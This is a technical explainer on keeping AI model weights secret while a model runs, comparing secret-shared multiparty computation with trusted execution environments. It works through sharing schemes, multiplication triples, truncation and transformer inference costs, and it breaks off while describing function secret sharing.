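# Secret-shared model weights: multiparty computation, trust between servers, and trusted execution environments

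## Why weights are exposed while a model runs

Secret sharing of model weights lets several servers run an AI model together without giving the model to any one of them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training; together with the architecture, which specifies the model's operations and their order, they make up the finished model. The owner splits each weight into shares, random-looking numbers that reveal nothing about the weight until enough of them are combined, and sends each server its own shares. The servers then run the model using secure multiparty computation (MPC), a branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a result from secret inputs without showing each other those inputs. The usual alternative is to keep the model whole inside a trusted execution environment (TEE, or enclave), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed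 to be able to read.

Both techniques exist because whoever copies the weights can run the model. A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training, which *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, gives as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the architecture, a much smaller secret that the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The stolen copy also runs without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

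Inference means running a trained model on a new input. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties. The model owner trained the model, or adapted someone else's with proprietary data. The user supplies the inputs and reads the outputs. The operator runs the machines, and either rents out computing capacity on which the owner builds a service or sells access to the model. The owner wants to keep the weights secret from the user and the operator, and the user wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the owner and the operator. The operator wants to be able to assure both that it can't read the weights, prompts or answers it hosts. One firm often fills two of these roles. An AI company with its own data centre is both owner and operator, so the conflict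 is between its employees who are responsible for the weights and those who maintain the servers.

### The gap that encryption leaves

The weights can stay encrypted for most of their existence. At the lowest of RAND's five security levels, a developer uses at least 128-bit encryption for weights on disk and on any untrusted network. The next level raises the minimum for storage to 256 bits and moves the keys into a key management system, a service that protects them and decrypts only for authorised callers.

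None of this protects the weights while the model runs. A layer of a neural network multiplies numbers derived from the input by weights and adds up the products. If a weight is 0.3 and the input is 2, the processor must compute 0.6. A standard cipher turns 0.3 into a string of bits with no usable relation to 0.3, so multiplying that string by 2 gives a meaningless result. The machine therefore decrypts the weights first and computes on the readable numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state in their white paper that the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference demands.

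The weights are also exposed for as long as the service runs. A commercial model has to answer at any hour, so accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that do the multiplying) constantly hold readable weights in memory, in as many copies as the traffic requires. The defender's one advantage is the size of the weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters and take up terabytes, and moving that much data off a machine is easier to notice than stealing a password.

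### Who can reach the readable copy

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and says that attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The choice between secret sharing and enclaves depends less on how an attacker gets in than on what access the attacker ends up with.

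An outside intruder gains whatever access rights the compromised program or stolen login had. If those rights cover only a storage bucket, the intruder gets encrypted files, which may still become readable years later if the cipher or the key service fails. If the intruder controls the operating system on a machine that serves the model, they can read the weights out of memory.

An administrator already has such rights and may not need to access memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the administrator account of a model owner on Amazon's cloud. The attacker uses the account to locate the encrypted weights and identify the key that encrypts them, makes one edit to the key service's access policy to allow decryption, and decrypts the weights. The account's legitimate holder could do the same. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant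 source of risk, and at its third security level RAND would allow no more than 20 people to copy the weights.

The cloud provider has access at a lower level than the administrator. It controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among many customers, and has physical access to the machine. If the owner of the weights also uses the provider's key service, the provider holds both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. Large developers increase this exposure by renting from several providers. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post, elsiejang1 points out that Anthropic runs its models on three companies' clouds and several makes of chip, and that the weights are only as secure as the weakest of these hosts.

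A state can order someone to hand over access instead of breaking in. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government is stealing in secret, and warns that organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically will have a significantly harder time than its discussion implies. A state can obtain the weights by serving an order on a single provider that holds them in readable form. If that provider holds only one share, the state gets random numbers unless it can also compel enough of the other share holders.

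The remaining case is a partner who must host the model, such as a customer that insists on running it in its own building or a regional data centre chosen because it is close to users. The owner must then protect the weights from the party that holds the hardware. That party can open the server and probe the circuit board unobserved, for as long as it likes. This arrangement is the hardest to defend, but it is also commercially attractive to offer, so it is a fair test of any design.

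### Two answers

One way to avoid exposing the weights is never to assemble them. Under MPC, each server computes on its shares and exchanges masked intermediate values with the others, and only the final answer becomes readable. Someone who copies the entire memory of one server gets numbers that are statistically independent of the model. The weights stay protected during use as well as in storage, because no readable copy exists anywhere in the serving system. However, the owner has to trust that not too many of the servers will pool their shares, and the traffic between servers adds overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, cites roughly five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, a small language model, in one MPC system.

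A trusted execution environment assembles the weights inside a boundary that the hardware enforces against the operating system, the hypervisor and the administrator. Before any weights go in, the hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which code is running, and the owner releases the decryption key only if that code is the expected program. The industry calls this confidential computing. Allen and colleagues report an overhead below 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA's hardware. But the owner depends on the chip maker and its firmware, on the absence of side channels (traces such as timing from which an attacker infers secrets), and on whoever guards the building. Allen and colleagues add that the protocol cannot rule out a manufacturer and a spy agency colluding to issue valid attestations for a fake enclave.

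### What it means for a server to be dishonest

MPC's guarantees always depend on how many servers misbehave, and how badly. For example, Alder, Birch and Cedar might each run one of three servers under a scheme in which one server's shares reveal nothing about the weights, but any two servers' shares are enough to rebuild them. The collusion threshold is the largest number of servers that can pool what they know without learning the secret, and here it is one. The scheme therefore relies on an honest majority, the assumption that the attacker controls fewer than half of the servers, which with three servers means at most one. If a scheme instead requires all three shares to determine each weight, its threshold is two, and the weights stay secret even if the attacker controls two of the servers.

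Servers can collude in this sense without any agreement between their operators. Alder and Birch count as colluding if their directors make a deal, but also if one intruder breaks into both or if both employ the same contractor as administrator. Three servers controlled through a single cloud account count as one server for this purpose.

Servers can also differ in how badly they misbehave. A semi-honest server follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn from everything it sees. For example, Birch might send every message correctly but keep a copy of all traffic to study afterwards. A malicious server may also deviate from the protocol in any way. Birch might send Cedar a wrong number and watch how the answer changes, or drop out halfway. A security proof against semi-honest servers no longer applies once one of them sends wrong numbers.

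The distinction between semi-honest and malicious servers roughly matches the attackers above. Someone who obtains a backup or a dump of a server's memory can only read what is there, so they have no more power than a semi-honest server. An intruder with full control of the machine can rewrite its software, so they must be treated as malicious. Because the owner is worried about that intruder, semi-honest security is a rather optimistic assumption for valuable weights.

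### What RAND asks for at the top levels

RAND defined its levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should withstand, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. An SL4 system can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which carry out more than a hundred of them a year. SL5 concerns the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, and RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

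Protection of the weights in use enters only at SL4, as confidential computing under three conditions:

- The TEE withstands physical attacks, which RAND said the GPU versions of the time did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only audited, signed code that outputs the model's response and nothing else.

RAND places this inside a physically separate installation whose hardware limits the rate of outgoing data. The suggested limit is about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, so a complete copy would take about twenty years to leak.

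SL5 allows two ways of storing the weights. One is to keep them in a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 gigabytes per month, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least twenty months. The other is to keep them only inside a special-purpose device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no function for outputting the weights. This device would be modelled on the hardware security modules that guard the root keys of internet encryption. RAND expected all production use to need such a device and knew of no existing implementation. In 2024 it stated that SL5 was not yet achievable.

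These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would suffice against everybody, while others held that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though RAND called it not ready for production in mid-2024. Allen and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version became generally available in June 2024, but they also stress that today's server TEEs are not built to resist a physical attacker. The first of RAND's three conditions is therefore still the difficult one to meet.

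Later guidance keeps the same threat and adds engineering detail. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, restate the SL5 attacker as an institution with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strict partitions, one-way data links and formally verified protocols between the parts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip providers and national security officials, working on a technical roadmap. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues for a national programme to reach SL5.

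### Three goals that are easy to run together

RAND's levels measure the secrecy of the weights, which means keeping others from obtaining a copy of the numbers. Protecting memory cannot fully ensure this secrecy, because a user may be able to reconstruct part of a model, or a close imitation, from its answers alone (model extraction).

Keeping users' inputs secret is a separate problem from keeping the weights secret, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress. If the operator decrypts each prompt on arrival and passes it into an enclave that holds the weights, the owner is fully protected, but the user has no protection against the operator. Conversely, a hospital that runs a freely downloadable model on patient records cares only about protecting the inputs, since the weights are already public.

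Shared control over use means that no party can decide alone to run the model or what to run it for. Keeping the weights secret does not ensure this, because a hosting partner whose enclave hides them completely could still run the model on tasks the owner would have refused. RAND likewise says that its SL5 device does not protect against abuse of legitimate interfaces.

Splitting the weights into shares can give each server a veto over running the model. If the protocol needs Alder, Birch and Cedar for every multiplication, Alder can halt a run by refusing to take part. But in the scheme where any two servers can rebuild the weights, Birch and Cedar can pool their shares and carry on without Alder, so Alder has a veto only as long as they don't. With an enclave, whoever decides when to release the key controls whether the model can start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for particularly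 risky models the owner keep the key service offline and connect it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This lets the owner control when the model starts, but that control is shared only if no one person can release the key alone.

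## How weights are split into shares and multiplied

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, but a weight is usually a decimal such as 0.3. Computers normally store decimals in floating point, where each number has its own exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. This is awkward under MPC because the servers would have to line up the points of numbers they aren't allowed to see. MPC systems for neural networks therefore usually use fixed point, which gives every value the same number of fractional digits.

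### From a decimal to an integer

*Low-Latency Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning Design via Secure MPC*, by Lin, Glani and Luo, describes the usual encoding, which multiplies a decimal by 2^f and rounds the result to the nearest integer. With f = 4, the weight 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 16 = 4.8, which rounds to 5. Dividing 5 by 16 to decode it gives 0.3125, which is too coarse for a real model. With f = 16, the same weight becomes 19,661 and decodes to about 0.300003.

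The servers then do all their arithmetic modulo 2^k, so a result that reaches 2^k wraps round to 0. The upper half of the range stands for negative numbers. Modulo 256, for example, −4 is represented as 252, because 252 + 4 wraps round to 0.

The modulus is usually 2^32 or 2^64 because ordinary processors already wrap integers at those sizes. A prime modulus also works, but processors have no built-in support for it. *Multi-Party Replicated Secret Sharing over a Ring* (2023) reports that operations modulo a power of two can run 10 to 33 times faster, though the advantage shrinks as the number of servers grows.

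### Additive shares

Suppose the owner splits the encoded weight 7 between two servers, run by Alder and Birch, using the small modulus 256. The owner draws a random number from 0 to 255, say 200, and sends it to Alder. The owner then sends Birch the weight minus that number, 7 − 200 = −193, which is 63 modulo 256. The two shares add up to 263, which is 7 modulo 256.

Alder's share reveals nothing about the weight, because the owner drew it without looking at the weight. Birch's share depends on the weight but also reveals nothing. A share of 63 could come from a weight of 7 and a random number of 200, or from a weight of 8 and a random number of 201. Each of the 256 possible weights fits exactly one random number, and all the random numbers were equally likely, so seeing 63 doesn't make any weight more probable than before. More computing power wouldn't help Birch, because there is no cipher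 to break.

The wrap-around is essential. OpenMined's introductory post *What is Secure Multi-Party Computation?* first splits 5 into 2 and 3, before introducing a modulus. If shares were ordinary positive numbers, whoever held the 3 would know that the secret was at least 3. The owner also has to draw a new random number for every weight. If the owner used 200 for two weights, Birch could subtract one of its shares from the other and learn the exact difference between the weights.

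With more servers, the owner draws random shares for all but one of them and gives the last server the share that makes them all add up to the weight. *LRD-MPC* (2026) states that the secret is safe as long as at least one server stays uncorrupted. With n servers, the collusion threshold is therefore n − 1, the highest possible. However, if one server loses its shares, the others hold only noise, and the owner has to share the model again from a separate copy.

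Each server stores one k-bit number for every weight, so sharing doesn't reduce the storage it needs. If the original weights took 16 bits each and the modulus is 2^64, each server needs four times as much storage as the original model.

### Shamir's polynomials

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) was written with cryptographic keys in mind, which are dangerous to keep in one place or to copy. Shamir's scheme lets the owner choose how many shares are needed to recover the secret. It uses the fact that two points determine a line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

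The secret is again 7, but arithmetic is now modulo the prime 257. The owner picks a random slope, say 100, and draws the line 7 + 100z, whose value at z = 0 is the secret. Alder gets the value at z = 1, which is 107, Birch gets 207 at z = 2, and Cedar gets 307 at z = 3, which wraps to 50. Alder and Birch can subtract their values to find the slope, 100, then subtract it from 107 to recover 7. Alder can't do this alone, because for every possible secret there is exactly one slope that gives 107 at z = 1.

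For a collusion threshold of t, the owner replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree t, and any t + 1 servers can recover the secret. The modulus must be prime because finding the polynomial from its points requires division, which isn't always possible with other moduli. For example, one can't divide by 2 modulo 256. Shamir notes that Blakley had recently found a different, somewhat less efficient threshold scheme.

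Shamir also points out that the owner can replace all the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. An intruder who took Alder's shares before the replacement and Birch's after it has points from two different lines, which don't reveal the secret. This is useful for model weights, which may stay on the same servers for months.

### Three servers with two shares each

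Many systems for neural networks use three servers and replicated sharing. The owner splits each weight into three additive shares and gives each server two of them. For example, 7 can be split into 200, 100 and 219, which add up to 519, which equals 7 modulo 256.

| Server | Stores | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 200 and 100 | 219 |
| Birch | 100 and 219 | 200 |
| Cedar | 219 and 200 | 100 |

Each server lacks one of the three shares, and without it every value of the weight is equally possible. Any two servers together hold all three shares, so the collusion threshold is one, the same as with Shamir's line. Each server stores two numbers per weight instead of one, but the servers can work modulo 2^64 and multiply efficiently.

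### Adding is free, multiplying is not

If the servers Alder and Birch hold additive shares of two numbers, each can add its own two shares to get a share of the sum, without sending anything to the other. They can also multiply a shared number by a public one without communicating, since each server multiplies its own share by the public number.

Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. Let the weight w = 7 be shared as 200 and 63, and the input x = 5 as 90 and 171. If each server multiplies its own two shares, Alder gets 200 × 90, which is 80 modulo 256, and Birch gets 63 × 171, which is 21. These add up to 101 instead of 35 because the cross terms, 200 × 171 and 63 × 90, are missing. Neither server can compute a cross term alone, since each holds only one of its factors.

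If the weights are secret, the servers must communicate to carry out the multiplication in every linear layer, the kind that multiplies inputs by weights. The system in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) hides only the user's data and treats the weights as public, so each server computes its matrix products locally and communicates only in the steps between them. Performance figures for systems with public weights are therefore a poor guide to the overhead of protecting a model.

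The first general protocols for computing on secrets date from the 1980s. Yao showed how two parties can do it, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended the result to any number of parties in 1987. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, and independently Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, built protocols on shares like Shamir's. In 1991, Beaver showed how to do most of the computation for a multiplication before the inputs are known. Recent systems such as *FuseFSS* (2026) still use his method as a standard component.

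### Multiplication triples

Beaver's method uses a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c* = *ab*. The servers hold shares of all three numbers but don't know the numbers themselves. Whoever makes the triples must not collude with a server, because anyone who knows *a* can use it to unmask a weight.

The servers use a to mask the weight and b to mask the input. They compute shares of e = w − a and d = x − b, which they can do locally, and then open e and d, meaning that they send each other their shares so that both can read the two numbers. Since w = a + e and x = b + d, the product is

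wx = c + eb + da + ed.

The servers can now easily compute shares of every term on the right. They already hold shares of c. The terms eb and da each multiply a shared number by a public one. The term ed is public, so one server adds it to its share.

The complete calculation modulo 256 looks like this:

| | Real value | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight w | 7 | 200 | 63 |
| input x | 5 | 90 | 171 |
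| a | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| b | 20 | 250 | 26 |
| c = ab | 220 | 100 | 120 |
| e = w − a | 252 (that is, −4) | 197 | 55 |
| d = x − b | 241 (that is, −15) | 96 | 145 |
| wx | 35 | 139 | 152 |

The servers reveal only e and d, so neither server sees the 7, the 5 or their product, 35. Alder computes 100 + (−4 × 250) + (−15 × 3) + (−4 × −15) = −885, which is 139 modulo 256. Birch computes 120 + (−4 × 26) + (−15 × 8) = −104, which is 152 modulo 256. The two results add up to 291, which is 35 modulo 256.

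Opening e is safe for the same reason a single share is. The opened value is 252, but the weight could be 7 with a mask of 11, or 8 with a mask of 12, and so on through all 256 possibilities. A server's own share of a doesn't rule any of them out, because it is random too.

A triple gives this protection only once, so servers must generate new triples for every operation, as *Flash* (2024) states. If the same a masked two weights, subtracting one opened number from the other would reveal the difference between the weights. The triple also doesn't ensure that a server sends the right share of e or d, so protection against malicious servers requires additional checks.

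### Multiplying without triples

Three servers with replicated shares can multiply without triples. Each number is split into three shares, so the product of two numbers has nine terms. Every server holds two shares of each number, so each term can be computed by at least one server. In *MPCache* (2025), each server multiplies its first share of w by its first share of x and adds the two cross terms between its first and second shares, while the other two servers compute the remaining six terms.

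The input 5 is split into 90, 60 and 111, and these shares are distributed among the servers in the same pattern as the weight's. Alder computes 200 × 90 + 100 × 90 + 200 × 60, which is 88 modulo 256. Birch gets 32 and Cedar gets 171 in the same way. The three results add up to 291, which is again 35 modulo 256.

Each server now holds only one share of the product but needs two to continue, so it sends its result to one neighbour. If Alder sent 88 unmasked, Cedar would have an equation for the shares of w and x it is missing, because it already knows two shares of each. To prevent this, the servers first add random masks that sum to zero. In *PraxiMLP* (2025), they add r0 − r1, r1 − r2 and r2 − r0 respectively, where r0, r1 and r2 are random numbers. Each pair of servers can generate one of these numbers from a key they share, so the servers can create the masks without exchanging messages.

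Araki and colleagues introduced this protocol in 2016 in *High-Throughput Semi-Honest Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority*. Keller (2025) states that each server sends one message per multiplication, and names two newer protocols, Astra and Trio, that rival it by moving part of the work into a preparation phase. Hu (2023), in *ABY3 Multiplication and Array Shuffling*, formally proved that a multiplication protocol of this family is secure against semi-honest servers.

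Shamir's shares also allow multiplication without triples, but only with an honest majority. If the weight and the input each lie on a line, then the products of the servers' shares lie on a parabola, and it takes three points to determine a parabola. In general the degree doubles from t to 2t, so there have to be at least 2t + 1 servers, and they must bring the degree down again before the next multiplication. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning*, describe the standard way to do this:

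1. The servers prepare a random number r that they hold in two forms, once on a polynomial of degree 2t and once on one of degree t.
2. They add the first form to the product and send the masked result to one server.
3. That server reconstructs product plus r, which looks random to it, and shares it out again with degree t.
4. Everyone subtracts the second form of r.

Most protocols for neural networks support at most four servers, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues simulated their version with 63.

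*Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, a 2025 survey, finds neither triples nor replicated sharing clearly better, because triples are more efficient after the user's query arrives, while replicated sharing does well when preparation is also counted. For the weights, the difference in collusion threshold matters more. Two servers with triples and three servers with replicated shares both have a threshold of one, but each server added to a triple-based system raises its threshold by one.

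### Whole matrices, and a mask that can stay

A linear layer multiplies a matrix of weights W by a matrix or list of inputs X. Computing each product separately would be wasteful, because a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would need almost 17 million triples per token, and the servers would have to open two numbers for each triple.

Mohassel and Zhang, in *SecureML*, a system from 2017 that trained models on shared data between two servers, used triples made of whole matrices instead. A and B are random matrices of the same shape as W and X, and C is their matrix product. The servers open E = W − A and D = X − B, and the formula stays the same apart from the order of the factors:

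WX = C + EB + AD + ED.

One mask per weight is now enough, even though each weight is used in many products. To process one token in the layer above, the servers open about 17 million numbers for E and 4,096 for D.

Almost all of that is E, which the servers only have to open once. Masks normally can't be reused because opening two different values under the same mask reveals their difference. But opening the same value under the same mask gives the same number again, so nobody learns anything new. Mohassel and Zhang used this for training data, which stays fixed while the weights change. When a finished model answers queries, the weights stay fixed and the inputs change, so *CryptGNN* (2025) keeps the mask on the weights and opens the masked weight matrix once for all later requests from the same client. After that, each server opens 4,096 numbers per token in this layer instead of 17 million.

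The inputs change, so every query needs a new B and a new C computed from the new B and the old A. If the servers reused B, they could subtract one opened D from another and get the exact difference between the two inputs. The preparation work therefore continues for as long as the model is in use.

With a permanent mask, the servers' shares of A are as sensitive as their shares of W, because once E is public, anyone who learns A can add it to E to recover the weights. Refreshing the shares of W, as Shamir suggests, is therefore pointless unless the servers refresh their shares of A at the same time.

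### Removing the extra digits

Multiplying two fixed-point numbers also multiplies their scales. With four fractional bits, the scale is 16, so 0.3 is rounded to 5 and the input 2 becomes 32. Their product, 160, has a scale of 256 and represents 160/256 = 0.625. Dividing it by 16 gives 10, which represents the same value at the original scale. Without this step, called truncation, the scale would grow with every layer. At 16 fractional bits, a product of four numbers would use all 64 bits for the fraction.

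Truncating a readable number means dropping its last bits. Mohassel and Zhang found that two servers can also truncate a shared number without communicating, which isn't obvious because the sum of the shares can wrap around. Alder drops the last bits of its share. Birch flips the sign of its share, drops the last bits and flips the sign back.

For example, modulo 65,536, the number 160 might be shared as 50,000 and 15,696. To divide by 16, Alder truncates its share to 3,125 and Birch truncates its share to 62,421. These add up to 65,546, which is 10 modulo 65,536, the correct result. The result can be off by one in the last place, which is harmless.

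Occasionally the method fails badly. It relies on the two shares wrapping round when added, which they nearly always do when the number is small and positive. But if Alder's random share is 100, Birch's is 60, and the sum does not wrap round. Truncation then gives 6 and 61,444, and their sum decodes to about −255 instead of 0.625. With these numbers, about one split in 400 fails.

A much larger modulus makes truncation failures rare. By Mohassel and Zhang's theorem, if all values stay below 2^32 and the modulus is 2^64, a truncation fails with probability at most 2^−31, or about one in two billion. The servers can also add up all the products for an output before truncating, so a layer needs one truncation per output instead of one per product.

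Harth-Kitzerow and Carle trace how this idea developed in *Truncation Untangled*. ABY3, a framework that Mohassel and Rindal published in 2018, extended it to three servers, which first have to rearrange their shares into two pieces. ABY3 also merged truncation with multiplication so that the servers send fewer messages. Exact methods exist, but they typically convert the shares into individual bits and back, which takes many more rounds of communication.

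Developers can easily overestimate how many fractional bits are safe. The Piranha system's developers recommended 26 fractional bits with a 64-bit modulus. A later group recommended 15 bits instead, after discovering that Piranha's experiments had concealed the failures by not drawing any random numbers for the shares. Harth-Kitzerow and Carle combined several truncation methods and matched the accuracy of an unprotected image-recognition network with shares of only 32 bits.

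Researchers have also disagreed about whether the low-overhead method is secure. Whether its result is off by one depends on the same random numbers that hide the secret, and Li and colleagues objected that this violates the usual definition of security for MPC. Santos and colleagues later proved the method secure under a modified definition that allows for this kind of rounding, so the disagreement is over which definition a proof should satisfy.

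### Why the values between layers must stay hidden

Even if users don't mind the servers reading their prompts, the activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, must stay hidden because they would reveal the weights. Making them public would otherwise remove the need for triples in linear layers, since multiplying a shared weight by a public input is local.

Suppose a single output has two secret weights. The servers open the result 7 on the inputs 1 and 1, and 10 on the inputs 2 and 1. Only the first input changed, by one unit, so the first weight is 3 and the second must be 4. Anyone who knows the inputs and outputs can work this out with school algebra, without breaking the sharing.

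A layer with 4,096 inputs works the same way. Each known pair of input and output vectors gives one equation for every row of the weight matrix, so 4,096 linearly independent input vectors and their outputs determine all the rows, however many there are. A language model passes one input vector through the layer for every token, so a few long prompts could be enough. Rounding would make the recovered weights slightly inaccurate, but more samples would reduce the error.

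*SLIP* (2024) considers a model split between two parties, one of which holds the valuable part of each weight matrix. It argues that if the parties exchange their results openly, the other party can solve for the complete matrix and subtract its own part to recover the valuable part.

Opening the activations only after the non-linear function that follows each linear layer adds little protection. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so every positive output still gives the attacker an equation in the weights, and the attacker only has to collect enough of them. It also adds little protection if ordinary text never produces 4,096 independent inputs. The attacker then can't determine the whole matrix, but can reproduce its effect on any combination of the inputs seen so far, which may be enough to run a copy.

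A public prompt saves the servers work only in the first layer. There they can multiply their shares of the weights by the prompt without communicating, as long as they keep the result in shares. After that, the activations depend on secret weights, so every later linear layer multiplies secret weights by secret activations. The final output must be revealed to the user, who with enough queries can set up equations about the last layer.

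## Running a language model on shares, and what it costs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which mostly multiply activations by weights. Servers can do these multiplications on shares with triples or replicated sharing. Transformers also apply a few non-linear functions between the multiplications, and these take very little time on an ordinary processor but most of the running time on shares. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026), a paper on a system that splits both model and input between two servers, cites earlier measurements in which these functions took over 77 percent of the running time. BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, answers in under a second on an ordinary machine but can take more than a minute under MPC.

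### One token's path through the model

LLaMA-7B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. It takes the initial vector from its embedding table, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The servers hold this table in shares, like the rest of the weights. If they are allowed to see the prompt, each server picks out its share of the right row. If the prompt is secret, the user can send the servers shares of a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table gives the right row, but takes 131 million multiplications instead of one lookup. Zhang, Zheng and Lou instead have the user compute the vector and send the servers shares of it. This leaks part of a secret model, because the user needs the embedding table, which contains about 2 percent of LLaMA-7B's weights.

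Each layer first normalises the vector to keep its numbers in a steady range. The servers square the 4,096 numbers, average the squares, and divide every number by the square root of that average. The square root and the division are harder to compute on shares than the squares and the average.

Attention then lets the token use information from the tokens before it. Three weight matrices turn the vector into a query, a key and a value. The servers keep the keys of all tokens so far in shares, and multiply the query by each key to get one score per token. Both factors are activations, so a permanent mask on the weights doesn't help.

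Softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The exponentials of large scores would overflow the fixed-point range, so the servers first subtract the highest score from every score. They find the highest score by comparing the scores in pairs, then comparing the winners, and so on, which takes seven stages for 128 tokens. The servers then use the proportions to form a weighted average of the values.

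The rest of the layer expands the vector to 11,008 numbers, applies an activation function to them and shrinks the result back to 4,096. LLaMA uses SiLU, and BERT and GPT-2 use a similar function, GELU. Both look like ReLU with the corner rounded off. Over all 32 layers, the servers evaluate SiLU about 352,000 times per token.

After the last layer, another weight matrix gives a score for each of the 32,000 tokens that could come next. The servers can send their shares of these scores to the user, who adds them up and picks a token. They can also compare the scores on shares and reveal only the highest-scoring token, which takes more computation but reveals less about the model to the user. The chosen token then becomes part of the input, and the servers repeat the process for every token of the answer.

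### Comparisons, exponentials and divisions

A server's share doesn't reveal whether a number is negative, because the sign depends on whether the sum of the shares wraps round. Suppose Alder's share is 200, modulo 256. If Birch's share is 52, the sum is 252, which stands for −4. If Birch's share is 60, the sum is 260, which wraps round to 4.

The servers can find out by redoing the addition bit by bit, with every bit in shares. The carry at each position depends on the position below it, so the bits can't all be processed at once. A good circuit needs a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of bits, as in the ReLU protocol of Zhang, Chen and colleagues. For 64 bits that is at least six rounds. (In a round, the servers exchange messages and wait for them to arrive before continuing.)

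Exponentials and divisions have no exact formula in additions and multiplications, so the servers approximate them in steps. *Technical Report on Secure Truncation with Applications to LLM Quantization* (Ugurbil, de Vega and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual methods. For e^x, the servers can compute (1 + x/n)^n with a large n. With n = 256, they square 1 + x/256 eight times, which for x = −1 gives 0.3672 instead of 0.3679.

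For division, the Newton–Raphson method improves a guess y for 1/a by replacing it with y(2 − ay). Starting from 0.5 as a guess for 1/1.5, it gives 0.625, then 0.664, then 0.6667. The inverse square root in normalisation works in a similar way. Each step takes at least two multiplications with truncation and needs the result of the previous one. The servers can process all the numbers in a layer in parallel, so a wider model needs more data per round but not more rounds, while a model with more layers does need more rounds.

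### Garbled circuits

Garbled circuits, which go back to Yao's work in the 1980s, avoid most of this waiting. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a common approach that uses secret sharing for the arithmetic and garbled circuits for the non-linear steps.

Alder first writes the function as a circuit of logic gates that work on single bits. The circuit adds the two servers' shares, computes the function, and masks the result to produce new shares. For each wire in the circuit, Alder draws two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, Alder encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels, and sends Birch the four encryptions in shuffled order.

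Birch needs one label for each input wire. Alder sends the labels for its own bits directly. Birch gets the labels for its bits by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver picks one of two items without seeing the other, and the sender doesn't learn which one was picked. With one label per input, Birch can decrypt exactly one of the four entries at each gate, so it can work through the circuit without learning what any label stands for.

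The number of rounds doesn't depend on the circuit's depth, but the circuit itself is large. Each gate has four 128-bit entries, or 64 bytes, and comparing two 64-bit numbers takes at least 64 gates, or about 4 kilobytes. One such comparison for each of LLaMA-7B's 352,000 SiLU evaluations would come to 1.4 gigabytes per token. Optimised versions need less data, but Alder still has to garble a new circuit each time, because a second set of labels for the same circuit would let Birch decrypt more than one entry per gate.

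### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing (FSS) moves most of the work to before the query. A party called the dealer prepares random material for the servers. For each number x that will enter a non-linear function, the dealer draws a random mask r and gives the servers shares of it. During the query, the servers reveal x + r to each other, which looks random to them, and then evaluate the function on this sum without further messages.

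Suppose x is −4, stored as 252 modulo 256, and the mask r is 30. The servers open the sum, 282, which wraps to 26. Negative numbers occupy 128 to 255, and adding the mask moves them to 158 to 255 and 0 to 29. Since 26 falls in that range, x is negative. The servers can't check this themselves, because knowing the range would reveal the mask. The dealer, who knows the range in advance, could make a table with a 1 for every opened value in the range and a 0 for every other value, and give each server a share of it. Each server would look up entry 26 in its share, and the two entries would add to 1.

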